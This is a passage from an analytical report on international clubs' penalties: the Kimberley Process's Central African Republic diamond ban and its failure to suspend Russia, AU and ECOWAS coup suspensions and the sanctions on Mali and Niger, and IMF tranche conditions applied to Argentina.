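From 2015 the scheme began reopening the trade zone by zone. A zone had to be under government control, free of rebel interference and safe to move around in, and officials had to be able to trace its diamonds. Eight districts in the south-west eventually qualified. In principle this rewarded the government for each area it secured, much like an instalment of EU money. But however much the government wanted to export, it could not meet the conditions in the north-east because it could not defeat the rebels there.

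Smuggling was common even before the ban. Experts put the smuggled share at 25–40% of production, according to *Illicit diamond flows CAR* (2022), a presentation from the Belgian research institute IPIS. The ban made smuggling the normal way to sell. UN investigators estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, out of the country since the ban began, as Gems2Jewellery's *Diamond Trafficking Still Financing CAR Conflict* reported.

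The reopened zones should have drawn some of this trade back into legal channels, but legal exports barely recovered. According to LandLinks, a website on land and resource rights, they were 11,526 carats in 2018, 97% below the 365,917 carats exported in 2012. Yet the US Geological Survey estimated that the country produced about 330,000 carats in 2017, of which 164,000 came from five zones where exports were legal. If those zones produced about as much in 2018, at most 7% of their diamonds left legally. The ban cannot directly explain why the rest did not. Traders blamed the scheme's own checks, which caused delays and made purchases harder to finance. In 2019 the Kimberley Process loosened these checks, letting officials export first and have the paperwork reviewed afterwards.

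Smuggling is the outside option here. Rough diamonds are tiny and valuable, and their origin is very hard to trace once they have been mixed or cut. In an invented example, a stone worth $100 with a certificate sells for $80 without one, so the ban costs the sellers only $20. The government loses its entire export tax on that stone, so it has more reason than the traders to want the ban lifted, but it may be unable to stop the rebels or the smugglers.

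Much of the $20 came out of the miners' pay. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, based on interviews with miners, traders and officials, finds that the embargo often harmed miners more than armed groups. The ban and falling diamond prices pushed many miners towards gold, which was not banned and became a growing source of money for the armed groups. The war would have reduced legal exports even without the ban. The ban clearly did not cut the rebels off from buyers, but how much they would have earned without it is unknown.

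### Readmission in 2024 and its results

The consensus rule made the Central African Republic's suspension hard to lift as well as to impose. Reopening stalled after 2019 as Western governments grew worried about Wagner, a Russian mercenary company that was fighting for the country's government and moving into the diamond trade. Russia put fully lifting the suspension on the agenda when it chaired the scheme in 2020 and 2021. The United Arab Emirates, whose city of Dubai buys most of the country's legal diamonds, pushed for it as chair in 2024. A review team visited that September, and the annual meeting in Dubai lifted the ban on 15 November, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*.

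Some evidence supported lifting the embargo. The UN Panel of Experts' *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745 (2024)* (2025) found that military operations since 2021 had increasingly loosened armed groups' hold on key mining areas. But IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* argues that the debate was largely political and that delegates paid little attention to reports of continuing insecurity. Their only condition was that the government report on its progress at two meetings in 2025. The other governments thus gave up most of their leverage at once, as the EU did when it released Poland's money.

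Results since then have been poor. Readmission made legal exports possible, but it gave traders who had spent eleven years smuggling little reason to stop. In January 2025 a 177-carat diamond, one of the largest ever found in the country, disappeared. *Captured Riches* (Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan, 2025) reports that a licensed South African trader had agreed to pay $5 million for it, but the deal collapsed after Wagner's local leader intervened, and no record of a legal export was found. One stone is not much evidence about a whole market, but officials had most reason to watch this one. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an international body that sets standards for openness about mining revenue, has suspended the country until 2027. *The Central African Republic Can Sell Diamonds Again* (Diarra, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government still had to rebuild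 its register of mining rights.

### Why Russia was never suspended

Russia is the world's largest diamond producer, and the state owns a large part of Alrosa, the country's main diamond mining company. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine and Western governments argued that diamond revenue was helping to finance the war.

The definition of conflict diamonds gave no basis for suspending Russia. It covers stones "used by rebel movements or their allies" to fight legitimate governments, and Russia's army is neither. The definition also refers to UN Security Council resolutions, which Russia can veto.

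Russia could block consensus too, on suspending it and on changing the definition. In 2022 Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali helped it by opposing even putting Ukraine on the agenda. Two years later Russia again used the consensus rule to prevent a discussion of the war, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024). A suspension would also have been expensive for others. Russia mines roughly 30% of the world's diamonds, and India's cutting industry, which employs more than a million people, would have lost one of its main suppliers.

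### The G7's separate ban

The G7 countries therefore acted outside the scheme, as they had when they left the G8. They did not need Russia's consent to stop buying its diamonds, and Americans alone buy around half the world's diamond jewellery. The United States banned direct imports of Russian diamonds in 2022, and the G7 and the EU jointly did the same from January 2024. That March they extended the ban to Russian stones of one carat or more cut in other countries, and in September to those of half a carat or more.

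The later stages are the hardest to enforce. Most Russian stones reach Western shops after being cut in India, and a Kimberley certificate covers only rough diamonds. A certificate may also list "mixed origin", which hides where a stone came from. The G7 therefore needed its own tracing system, but the EU has postponed making it compulsory more than once.

Moscow says the ban has failed. Alexei Moiseev, a deputy finance minister, said he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond and that G7 buyers would bear the cost through higher prices, according to Коммерсантъ's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026). He said trade is moving to India, the Gulf and, to some extent, China. His ministry also argues that Russia's share of the market is too large for separate origin checks to work, according to РБК's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации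 алмазов* (2026).

Some figures fit this account. In 2025 Russia's diamond exports fell by only 2% by weight, although its companies cut production by 15.5% to support prices. EU exports of rough diamonds fell by 26%, or more than $1 billion, according to *Стоимость экспорта алмазов странами ЕС снизилась на 26 процентов* (2026), a report on Kimberley data by the Russian state agency РИА Новости. But demand for natural diamonds was falling everywhere, so the ban can explain only part of Europe's loss. Russia may also have had to sell at a discount, which a figure by weight would not reflect. The ban has clearly not stopped Russia from exporting, but it has probably reduced what Russia earns from each stone by an amount that these figures don't measure.

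IPIS credits the ban with significant advances in tracing diamonds, a useful side effect. These advances could help buyers avoid stones from Central African conflict areas, or Russian stones that smugglers have relabelled as Central African.

### Is consensus worth keeping?

The argument for consensus is that a scheme without the large producers would certify very little. In 2002 the negotiators needed every major mining, trading and cutting country, and several would not have joined a body that could outvote them. Russia treated its production figures as a state secret at the time, but by 2004 it was sharing them with the other participants, and the scheme's statistics became the best public source on the trade.

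Another reason for requiring consensus is that the members have to carry out any ban themselves. If a majority voted to suspend Russia but India kept buying its diamonds, the suspension would have little effect, and India might leave the scheme. This is a good reason to seek the agreement of the main buyers, but a much weaker one for letting the accused government vote on its own case.

Defenders can also point to a reported fall in conflict diamonds from 4% to 1% of sales in the formal market. Beevor notes that some observers give the scheme part of the credit for rebels' declining use of diamonds. However, the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme began, so much of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

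Global Witness, which had helped to create the scheme, left it in December 2011, a month after the decision on Marange. It cited the failures over Zimbabwe, Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire, and argued that certificates gave consumers false assurance. Partnership Africa Canada, which published Smillie's critique, later renamed itself IMPACT and left in 2017. The scheme lost some of its best investigators when the two groups left. Other groups stayed as the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which walked out of negotiations in November 2023 but later returned.

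Smillie proposed that when consensus fails, 75% of the participants present should be able to suspend a member. This would remove the accused state's veto, and might well have led to the suspension of Venezuela, which had few defenders. It would probably not have been enough to suspend Russia. With 51 participants present, as at the 2026 meeting, a suspension would need 39 votes, so 13 participants could block it. The EU's 27 countries share a single vote, while the African Diamond Producers Association has 15 member countries. Many of these producers have opposed extending the scheme to abuses by governments, so they might well have voted against suspending Russia.

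### The New Delhi meeting of December 2026

Participants have tried for years to change the definition of conflict diamonds. They came close in 2019, and in May 2025 the African producers proposed wording that the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, said had broad support. Five days of talks in Dubai that November ended in deadlock. Western governments wanted the definition to include armed forces acting for a state, but many African producers said this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The civil society coalition said that vetoes came from all sides, so Russia was not the only obstacle.

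The next attempt came at a meeting in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In an interview published on the opening day, Moiseev had said that the definition would not be discussed and that the existing one had proved effective. Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's president, nevertheless asked delegates for an immediate decision. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the delegates left the definition unchanged and, according to the coalition, could not even agree to acknowledge concerns about Russia's war. They did agree on four administrative matters, including how to fund the scheme's secretariat until 2029. VanderLinden said he would ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to take up the definition again.

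## Coup suspensions in the African Union and ECOWAS

The African Union (AU), which every African state has joined, can suspend a member without its consent. Since 2020 it has suspended eight countries after coups, usually within days. Five of them also belonged to the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which had fifteen members until 2025 and can impose much harsher penalties. Three of these, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, left ECOWAS in January 2025 without holding the elections it had demanded.

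### The rules against coups

The AU took over its rule on coups from its predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity. The OAU's *Lome Declaration* (2000) lists four unconstitutional changes of government: the overthrow of an elected government by the military, by mercenaries or by rebels, and an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a fair election. The new rulers get up to six months to restore constitutional order. During that time, their country cannot take part in the organisation's decision-making bodies, but it remains a member and still owes its contributions. If the rulers refuse to restore order, the other members are supposed to add targeted sanctions such as visa bans and trade restrictions, while sparing ordinary citizens.

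Article 30 of the Constitutive Act, the AU's founding treaty, bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from the AU's activities. The Peace and Security Council, a body of fifteen elected member states, applies the rule. It prefers consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, and a state does not take part when its own situation is under discussion. A junta therefore cannot veto its own suspension, which Russia was able to do in the Kimberley Process.

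For states that have ratified the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, Article 25 also bars the perpetrators of a coup from standing in the election held to restore democracy. It allows the AU's heads of state to impose economic penalties as well.

ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) declares "zero tolerance" for power won by unconstitutional means, but suspension is the heaviest of the three penalties it lists. The *Supplementary Act A/SP.13/02/12 on Sanctions Against Member States* (2012) expanded the list to fifteen, including frozen loans, travel bans, asset freezes, an arms embargo and, finally, "legitimate force". It also bars coup leaders from running for president. The act does not mention closing borders or banning trade, but its list is not exhaustive and ECOWAS has done both. The presidents of the member states decide on sanctions,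 and no court can hear an appeal.

The AU thus mostly takes away a country's seat. It usually leaves economic pressure to regional bodies such as ECOWAS, which can damage a country's economy, and sometimes endorses that pressure. In January 2022, the AU's Peace and Security Council backed all of the ECOWAS sanctions on Mali, as ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2022) of 3 February noted.

### Suspensions since 2020

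The table shows the position in early December 2026. Sudan, Gabon and Madagascar do not belong to ECOWAS.

| Country | Coup | AU suspension | ECOWAS measures | Election since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020 and May 2021 | August to October 2020, and since June 2021 | Suspension; closed borders and financial sanctions in 2020 and from January to July 2022 | None |
| Guinea | September 2021 | September 2021 to January 2026 | Suspension, travel bans and asset freezes | December 2025, won by the coup leader |
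| Sudan | October 2021 | Since October 2021 | – | None |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | Since January 2022 | Suspension | None |
| Niger | July 2023 | Since August 2023 | Closed borders, trade ban, asset freeze and threat of force; sanctions lifted in February 2024 | None |
| Gabon | August 2023 | August 2023 to April 2025 | – | April 2025, won by the coup leader |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | Since October 2025 | – | None |
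| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Since November 2025 | Suspension | None; postponed to November 2028 |

The first suspension of Mali ended after two months, when the army installed a civilian-led transitional government. Seven months later Colonel Assimi Goïta, the coup leader who had become vice-president, arrested the interim president and prime minister and took over.

In Guinea-Bissau the army seized power three days after an election, before officials had announced the result. It promised a new vote for 6 December 2026. On 26 November, the anniversary of the coup, the transitional president moved the vote to November 2028, saying the technical, material and financial conditions were not in place, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). ECOWAS asked him to reconsider, offered practical help and urged him to talk to Senegal, its mediator.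 Xinhua's *ECOWAS urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider political transition extension* (2026) reports no new penalties. The head of the AU Commission expressed "deep concern" and asked for a new timetable (Executive Digest's *Guiné-Bissau* (2026)). Nearly five years earlier, ECOWAS had closed its members' borders with Mali over a similar delay. It has since lost three members, which probably partly explains its caution now.

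Madagascar's timetable is also slipping. Its ruler, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, gave southern Africa's regional bloc a two-year plan, with a presidential election due before December 2027 (Mandimbisoa R., *Transition de la Refondation*, 2026). In August he said he had not set an election date (allAfrica, *Madagascar*, 2026). By October he was refusing political dialogue, and facilitators were still being trained for the national consultation that was supposed to come first (Oeil d'Afrique, *Transition à Madagascar : Randrianirina refuse le dialogue*, 2026).

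The AU suspended Sudan for a coup led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who since April 2023 has been fighting a civil war that the AU would like to help end. Saeed and Weldemariam argue in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* that suspension made it harder for the AU to deal directly with the people who would have to agree to a settlement. The AU has worked around its own rule, for example in August 2026, when a delegation from its Peace and Security Council met Burhan at his palace in Khartoum (allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026)).

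### Readmitting coup leaders

Guinea and Gabon, the two countries that held elections, each elected the officer who had seized power, and the AU readmitted both. Guinea is the more awkward case because ECOWAS had prohibited this outcome. In September 2021 it demanded elections within six months and barred members of the junta from running for president, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The election came more than four years later, and the coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, won. He took the oath on 17 January 2026, and five days later the Peace and Security Council congratulated him and lifted the suspension. Saeed and Weldemariam point out that this is hard to reconcile with Article 25 of the Charter.

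The AU had done much the same in 2014, when it readmitted Egypt after Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who had led the 2013 coup, won a presidential election. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reported that Randrianirina met Sisi in Egypt in July 2026 to seek help in changing the Peace and Security Council's position. He may have had Egypt's readmission in mind.

The practical argument for readmission is that the AU has few alternatives. Suspended governments that have just won an election will not hold another to please the AU, and the AU would lose access to them if it excluded them permanently. Some coups are also popular. Guinea's followed a disputed constitutional change that had let President Alpha Condé seek a third term, and Saeed and Weldemariam write that not everyone there saw the army's intervention as a break with legality.

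But the ban on candidacy was the part of the rule that attacked the motive for a coup. Without it, an ambitious officer can expect to lose a seat at AU meetings for a few years and then get it back as an elected president. The ban has worked before. After an earlier takeover in Madagascar in 2009, regional leaders pressed both the man who had taken power, Andry Rajoelina, and the president he had ousted to stay out of the 2013 election. Neither ran, and the AU readmitted the country under a third man. (Rajoelina won the presidency in 2018 and lost it to Randrianirina's coup in 2025.)

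The AU has also been selective about which countries it suspends. When Chad's president died in April 2021 and the army installed his son, bypassing the constitutional successor, the AU did not suspend the country. Deya argues in *Reflecting on 25 years of the AU Constitutive Act* that such inconsistency has steadily eroded the AU's credibility.

### Do suspensions deter coups or end them?

Research from before the recent coups was fairly encouraging. Marinov and Goemans (2014), in *Coups and Democracy*, found that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most of those after 1991 led to competitive elections. Countries that depended heavily on Western aid were the first to hold them. This suggests that coup leaders responded more to losing money than to losing a seat. Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups d'État in Africa, 1950–2014*, credited the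 African rules with helping to reduce coups.

The effect of the rules is hard to separate from other changes in Africa after the Cold War, including the spread of elections and of aid with political conditions. Coups have also returned while the rules were still in force. Soldiers carried out ten successful coups in the eight countries in the table, two of them in countries that the AU had already suspended or had readmitted only months before. None of the eight has since returned to an elected civilian government led by someone other than the coup leader.

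There might have been more coups without suspension, so this does not prove that it has no effect. But a general loses little even if his country is certain to lose its seat. In the terms used earlier, p and s are both close to 1 for an AU suspension, which is rare among the clubs in these cases, but L is too small for that to matter.

### The 2022 sanctions on Mali

ECOWAS had reason to think larger penalties would work. In April 2012, after an earlier coup in Mali, it closed the borders and cut off the country's access to the regional central bank. Within days the junta agreed to hand power to an interim civilian president.

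Goïta's government had promised ECOWAS an election by 27 February 2022. On 31 December 2021 it proposed the end of 2026 instead, and a week later the end of 2025. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2022) of 9 January called this "totally unacceptable". ECOWAS members recalled their ambassadors, closed their land and air borders with Mali, stopped most trade and froze the state's assets in central and commercial banks. Mali also belongs to the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a currency and a central bank. According to Universiteit Leiden's *ECOWAS imposes heavy sanctions on Mali following refusal to hold elections* (2022), the union cut Mali off from regional financial markets.

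The sanctions exempted food, medicine, fuel and electricity, but Mali could not move money to its creditors and missed more than $300 million in debt payments. Herders and traders lost their usual buyers in neighbouring countries, and Senegal temporarily lost its largest export market.

Despite the blockade, goods still moved through Guinea, whose own junta kept the border open, and through Mauritania, which does not belong to ECOWAS. Mali retaliated by recalling its ambassadors and closing its borders, according to a UN briefing to the Security Council. Large crowds rallied in Bamako in support of the government.

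The Malian government also challenged the sanctions on legal grounds, arguing in a communiqué that presidents could not order an independent central bank to freeze a member's assets (Gouvernement du Mali, 2022). In March 2022 the monetary union's own court ordered the union to suspend its measures, but they stayed in place until July.

On 3 July 2022 ECOWAS lifted the economic sanctions, after Mali had passed a new electoral law and set a presidential election for February 2024. Six months of pressure had brought the promised date forward by 22 months. ECOWAS had said in January that it would lift the sanctions gradually, and only after satisfactory progress in carrying out the timetable, but it lifted them when the timetable had barely begun. In September 2023 Mali postponed the election indefinitely. It did not hold one by the 2025 date that ECOWAS had earlier found unacceptable, and that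 year Goïta received a renewable five-year term without a vote.

ECOWAS might have done better to lift the sanctions in stages, for instance by reopening the borders first and keeping the assets frozen until voters had registered. This probably would not have produced an election, because Goïta stood to lose so much by holding one, but it would have left ECOWAS with some leverage in September 2023. In July 2026 the head of the AU Commission was in Bamako, still trying to bring Mali back to constitutional rule through diplomacy (Afriquinfos' *Dialogue UA-Mali* (2026)).

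### The ultimatum to Niger

On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later ECOWAS gave the junta one week to reinstate him and said it might otherwise use force. Under a 2012 ECOWAS act, members should apply sanctions in increasing order of severity. They threatened force, the last sanction listed, almost at once in the hope of reversing the coup before the junta consolidated power.

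The threat soon lost credibility. Nigeria would have had to supply most of the troops, but its senate refused to endorse an intervention, and many people in northern Nigeria have relatives and customers across the border. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against themselves. After the deadline passed on 6 August, ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare but never sent it.

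The economic sanctions on Niger were harsher than those on Mali. ECOWAS at first made no general exemption for food or medicine, and Nigeria cut off the electricity exports that provided most of Niger's supply. Food prices rose, aid shipments waited at the border with Benin, and the government cut its planned spending for the year by 40%. Niger was already one of the poorest countries in the world, so the sanctions did the most harm to people with little influence over the junta.

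ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions on 24 February 2024, citing humanitarian reasons. The junta had conceded nothing and still held Bazoum prisoner. In March 2025 the junta's leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, began a five-year term without an election.

### Why pressure worked in the Gambia

ECOWAS had succeeded with a similar threat in the Gambia. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled since a coup in 1994, lost the election of December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded, then changed his mind a week later. West African presidents visited him several times to persuade him to go, and the AU announced that it would stop recognising him on 19 January 2017, when his term ended. That day Barrow took his oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and several thousand troops, mostly Senegalese, entered the Gambia. They paused for a last round of talks. Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January, and there was almost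 no fighting.

The threat was credible. Senegal surrounds the Gambia except on the coast, its army was far larger, and its government wanted Jammeh gone. The Gambian army chief said his men would not fight. Barrow had just won an election and could invite the troops in, while Jammeh had quarrelled with most of the governments that might have protected him. The mediators also made it easier for him to leave, because he could go abroad safely and take much of his property.

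Niger offered none of these advantages. It is more than a hundred times the size of the Gambia, its army backed the coup, its elected president was a hostage, and two neighbours had promised to fight on the junta's side.

Force also helped in Benin on 7 December 2025, when soldiers announced on television that they had removed the president. Nigerian aircraft struck the mutineers the same day, at the request of a government that still controlled most of its army, and the coup failed. Both successful interventions protected an elected leader who was free to ask for help, and ECOWAS acted before the leader's opponents had consolidated power.

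### Why three members left

In September 2023 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger signed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. They called its sanctions inhumane, accused it of serving foreign powers and complained that it had not helped them fight jihadist insurgents. They wanted to leave immediately, but the ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, so their membership ended on 29 January 2025.

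The timing suggests that ECOWAS drove Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger out. They signed their defence pact seven weeks after the ultimatum to Niger, and gave notice of their exit while Niger was still under sanctions. ECOWAS seems to have accepted part of the blame, since it lifted most of those sanctions within a month of the notice, but the three countries did not come back.

Others put more weight on outside backers, above all Russia. The juntas expelled French troops and turned to Russian fighters and weapons, which gave them protection without requiring them to hold elections. In Mali this partnership began before the heavy sanctions, so the sanctions cannot have caused it. In the communiqué of 9 January 2022 that imposed them, ECOWAS already expressed concern about reports of private security personnel arriving in the country.

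Burkina Faso is the best evidence that sanctions alone don't explain the withdrawals from ECOWAS, because it left even though ECOWAS, which had suspended it, never closed its borders or stopped its trade. Guinea supports the same conclusion, because its junta stayed in ECOWAS and waited for readmission despite the country's suspension and sanctions on its leaders.

Russia's support is also only a partial explanation, because Russia could supply fighters but not ports, jobs for migrants or a market for cattle. Most likely, the three governments wanted to escape deadlines for elections they did not intend to hold, and Russian backing made this look safer. The threat against Niger then gave them a reason to act together and a good argument to offer their citizens.

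Leaving also harmed the three countries less than it might have. ECOWAS asked its remaining members to keep recognising their passports and admitting their goods on the old terms until it negotiated a new arrangement. Millions of people from the Sahel live in the coastal states, and coastal traders depend on Sahelian customers, so cutting these ties would have hurt both sides.

### Why they kept the currency

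All three countries remained in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, even though it had taken part in the sanctions on Mali and Niger and its freeze on their accounts was probably the most painful part. They also kept its currency, the CFA franc, which has a fixed exchange rate with the euro guaranteed by France, although all three juntas had built their popularity on opposing French influence.

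Leaving the currency union would be much harder for the three than giving up seats at summits. They would need a new central bank, foreign reserves and a currency that people trusted, all while fighting a war. If savers expected the new money to lose value, they would move their savings abroad before the change. The governments would also find it harder to borrow, since they sell much of their debt to banks elsewhere in the union. The union also has its own customs-free market, which includes the ports of Dakar, Abidjan, Lomé and Cotonou, so by staying in it the three kept many of the trade benefits they would otherwise have lost by leaving ECOWAS.

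The union also asked less of them. It has no equivalent of the ECOWAS rule on coups, and it did not demand elections after lifting its sanctions. It is therefore unclear whether the three stayed more because of the large benefits or the light conditions. If the union had insisted on elections, they might have left despite losing those benefits. They have already founded a joint investment bank, and their leaders have talked about creating a currency of their own.

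Although the AU had suspended the three countries, they also stayed in it, probably because membership required almost nothing of them. Of these three African bodies, they left only ECOWAS, which had both made serious demands and tried to enforce them.

The shared currency has kept the three governments in the union, but it has not made them hold elections. Using the currency to put pressure on members again would also be risky for the union, because when Mali stopped paying its debts in 2022, the unpaid creditors included banks in other member countries.

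## IMF lending in instalments

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency. It pays out most loans in instalments, called tranches, which it releases only after reviewing what the borrower has done. A government that breaks its promises to the IMF is very unlikely to lose its membership, but it may have to wait for its next instalment.

### How the conditions work

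IMF staff negotiate a programme with the borrowing government. The Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent all 191 member countries, then decides whether to approve it. The Board usually acts by consensus but can decide by majority, with votes weighted roughly by the size of each country's economy. A borrower therefore cannot veto decisions about its own programme. Argentina, the IMF's largest borrower, has less than 1% of the votes.

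The IMF's guidelines normally limit conditions to subjects such as budgets, exchange rates and banking. A condition can require a result or a particular action. There are four main kinds:

- Prior actions are steps that a government must take before the Board approves a loan or completes a review, such as passing a budget.
- Performance criteria are measurable limits, such as a minimum level of foreign reserves on a set date. If a government misses one, it needs a waiver from the Board to get the next tranche.
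- Indicative targets are also numerical, but a government that misses one does not need a waiver.
- Structural benchmarks are reforms, such as a new tax plan. They do not need waivers either, though the Board considers them when it judges the whole programme.

According to the IMF's factsheet on conditionality, the Board can waive a missed performance criterion if it believes that the programme will still succeed, for example because the miss was small or temporary or because the government is correcting it. Some reforms were also performance criteria until 2009, when the IMF abolished criteria of that kind, so a missed reform no longer automatically holds up the money. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018) singles out this change as important.

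Waivers keep a programme going when a government has had bad luck, but they make the threat to withhold money less believable. According to a 2002 IMF paper, staff had come to interpret the guidance on waivers so loosely that it had lost much of its force.

### Argentina's 2025 programme

On 11 April 2025 the IMF's Board approved a loan of $20 billion over four years to Argentina's government under President Javier Milei. The IMF paid $12 billion immediately (IMF, 2025). The rest depended on reviews, as the schedule in the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) shows. The schedule gives amounts in special drawing rights (SDR), the IMF's unit of account, each worth about $1.30 when the loan began.

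| Available from | SDR (millions) | Share of loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | 9,160 | 60% | Paid on approval |
| 15 June 2025 | 1,529 | 10% | Paid on 31 July 2025, with a waiver |
| 23 January 2026 | 763 | 5% | Paid on 21 May 2026, with a waiver |
| 31 July 2026 | 636 | 4% | Board decision due in mid-December 2026 |
| January 2027 to January 2029 (five tranches) | 3,179 | 21% | Not yet due |

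Argentina has struggled most with the target for its foreign reserves, which it needs to survive a shock and repay its debts. The target covers net reserves, which are what the central bank holds minus some of what it owes in foreign currency, so the figure can be negative. On 13 June 2025 it had to be at least −$1.1 billion, but it was −$4.7 billion. The IMF's *First Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2025) attributes part of the gap to unexpected losses of about $1.5 billion in the weeks before the programme began. The government had also chosen to let the new exchange rate settle and keep inflation falling before rebuilding reserves.

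The Board granted a waiver, and the IMF released about $2 billion on 31 July (IMF 2025). It also adjusted the later reserve targets, and the government promised to return to the original path by the end of 2027.

Argentines bought dollars heavily before the congressional elections in October, and the authorities sold reserves to support the peso. The US Treasury offered a $20 billion credit line, of which Argentina used $2.5 billion. Net reserves still ended the year about $10 billion below the target, a much larger gap than before.

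This time the IMF made Argentina wait for the third tranche, about $1 billion. The money was available from 23 January 2026, but the two sides reached a preliminary agreement only in April, after a review that had "dragged on for months", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *IMF reaches agreement with Argentina on loan programme review* (2026). On 21 May the Board waived the missed target, lowered the one for June and released the money. The Buenos Aires Times' *IMF approves about US$1-billion disbursement for Argentina in fresh win for Milei* (2026) called the decision a vote of confidence in the president.

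Argentina had started to correct the shortfall before the tranche became available. Its central bank began buying dollars daily at the start of January and had bought about $7.5 billion by early May. IMF staff cited these purchases when they supported the waiver, so the review gave Argentina a reason to keep buying. Buying had also become easier, because Argentines who had hoarded dollars before the election were now selling them.

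Argentina met its reserve and budget targets for the third review (Arbia, *Cómo seguirá el acuerdo con el FMI luego de la aprobación*, 2026). The reserve target had been lowered, and so had the goal for the 2026 budget surplus before interest payments, from 2.2% of GDP to 1.4% (Morales, *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*, 2026). IMF staff and the government reached agreement in late October (La Capital de Mar del Plata, *El FMI y la Argentina alcanzaron un acuerdo técnico*, 2026). The Board is due to meet in mid-December to consider releasing about $900 million (La Capital de Mar del Plata, *El FMI se reunirá a mediados de diciembre para habilitar el desembolso*, 2026). The government wants the money soon because it has debt payments coming up (Política Argentina, *El FMI definirá en diciembre si libera otros u$s900 millones*, 2026).

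So far, missing the reserve target twice has delayed IMF payments to Argentina but not reduced them. The remaining tranches were also small, because the IMF had paid 60% of the loan before the first review. The IMF had little choice, since a country with almost no usable reserves needs money at once. But for a government facing an election, a weaker peso and higher inflation were probably worse than a delay in receiving $1 billion.

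A failed review would have cost Argentina more than the tranche, because other lenders pay attention to the IMF's judgment. In May 2026 the World Bank and two regional development banks were preparing to guarantee about $4 billion in commercial loans to the country, and they might have hesitated if the IMF programme had collapsed.

### Sanctions on members

A government that misses a programme target has not broken the IMF's founding treaty, so it keeps its full rights as a member. The treaty imposes other duties, such as repaying loans on time and supplying accurate economic data. Article XXVI sets out three penalties for a member that breaches them, each harsher than the last:

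| Penalty | Support required |
|---|---|
| The member can no longer borrow from the IMF's general resources | Majority of votes cast in the Executive Board |
| The member loses its voting rights | 70% of total voting power |
| The member must withdraw | A majority of governors, holding 85% of total voting power |

The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block an expulsion alone.

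The IMF rarely goes beyond the first penalty. It gained the power to suspend members' voting rights only in 1992, and used it against Sudan in 1993, Zaire in 1994, and Liberia and Zimbabwe in 2003. All four had fallen behind on payments to the IMF, and all four later recovered their voting rights. The IMF also began procedures to expel Sudan and Zimbabwe but completed neither.

Czechoslovakia is the only country the IMF has forced out. Its communist government changed the value of the currency in 1953 without consulting the IMF and refused to supply the economic data required of members. The IMF barred it from borrowing that November. In September 1954 the governors voted to require its withdrawal, and its membership ended on 31 December. Czechoslovakia was by then part of the Soviet bloc's economy and had little to lose by leaving. It rejoined in 1990, after the communist government fell.

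The IMF has also penalised Argentina as a member. In February 2013 it censured the country for publishing unreliable figures on inflation and growth, its first censure of any country. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after an election had brought in a new government that overhauled the statistics. The breakthrough in the Article 7 case against Hungary also followed an election.

### How often programmes break down

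The IMF withholds loan instalments far more often than it punishes members. Michael Mussa and Miguel Savastano, two IMF economists, examined loans approved between 1973 and 1997 and found that in more than a third of them, the IMF had paid out less than half of the agreed sum. Some of these governments had recovered and no longer needed the money, so a low payout did not always mean that the programme had failed.

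In *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (2003), Anna Ivanova and colleagues studied compliance in 170 programmes approved between 1992 and 1998. They found that 44% broke down permanently, meaning that the government never completed the final review or the IMF did not approve the next stage. About 70% were interrupted at least once.

A 2005 review by the IMF found fewer permanent interruptions than before, but no decline in temporary ones or in the average delay to reviews. It also found that governments had become better at eventually carrying out reforms for which they had received waivers. This is some evidence that a waiver can postpone a reform without ending it.

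In its *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019), the IMF judged about three-quarters of its programmes from September 2011 to the end of 2017 at least partly successful. But the IMF was assessing its own programmes, and a programme can succeed because exports recover. Bernhard Reinsberg, Thomas Stubbs and Alexander Kentikelenis studied programme interruptions from 1980 to 2015 in *Unimplementable by Design?* (2022). They found that programmes with more structural conditions were more likely to break down, and argue that programme design is partly to blame. The IMF may also ask for more reforms where the problems are worse, which would make it look as though the conditions had caused the failures.

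### Favoured borrowers

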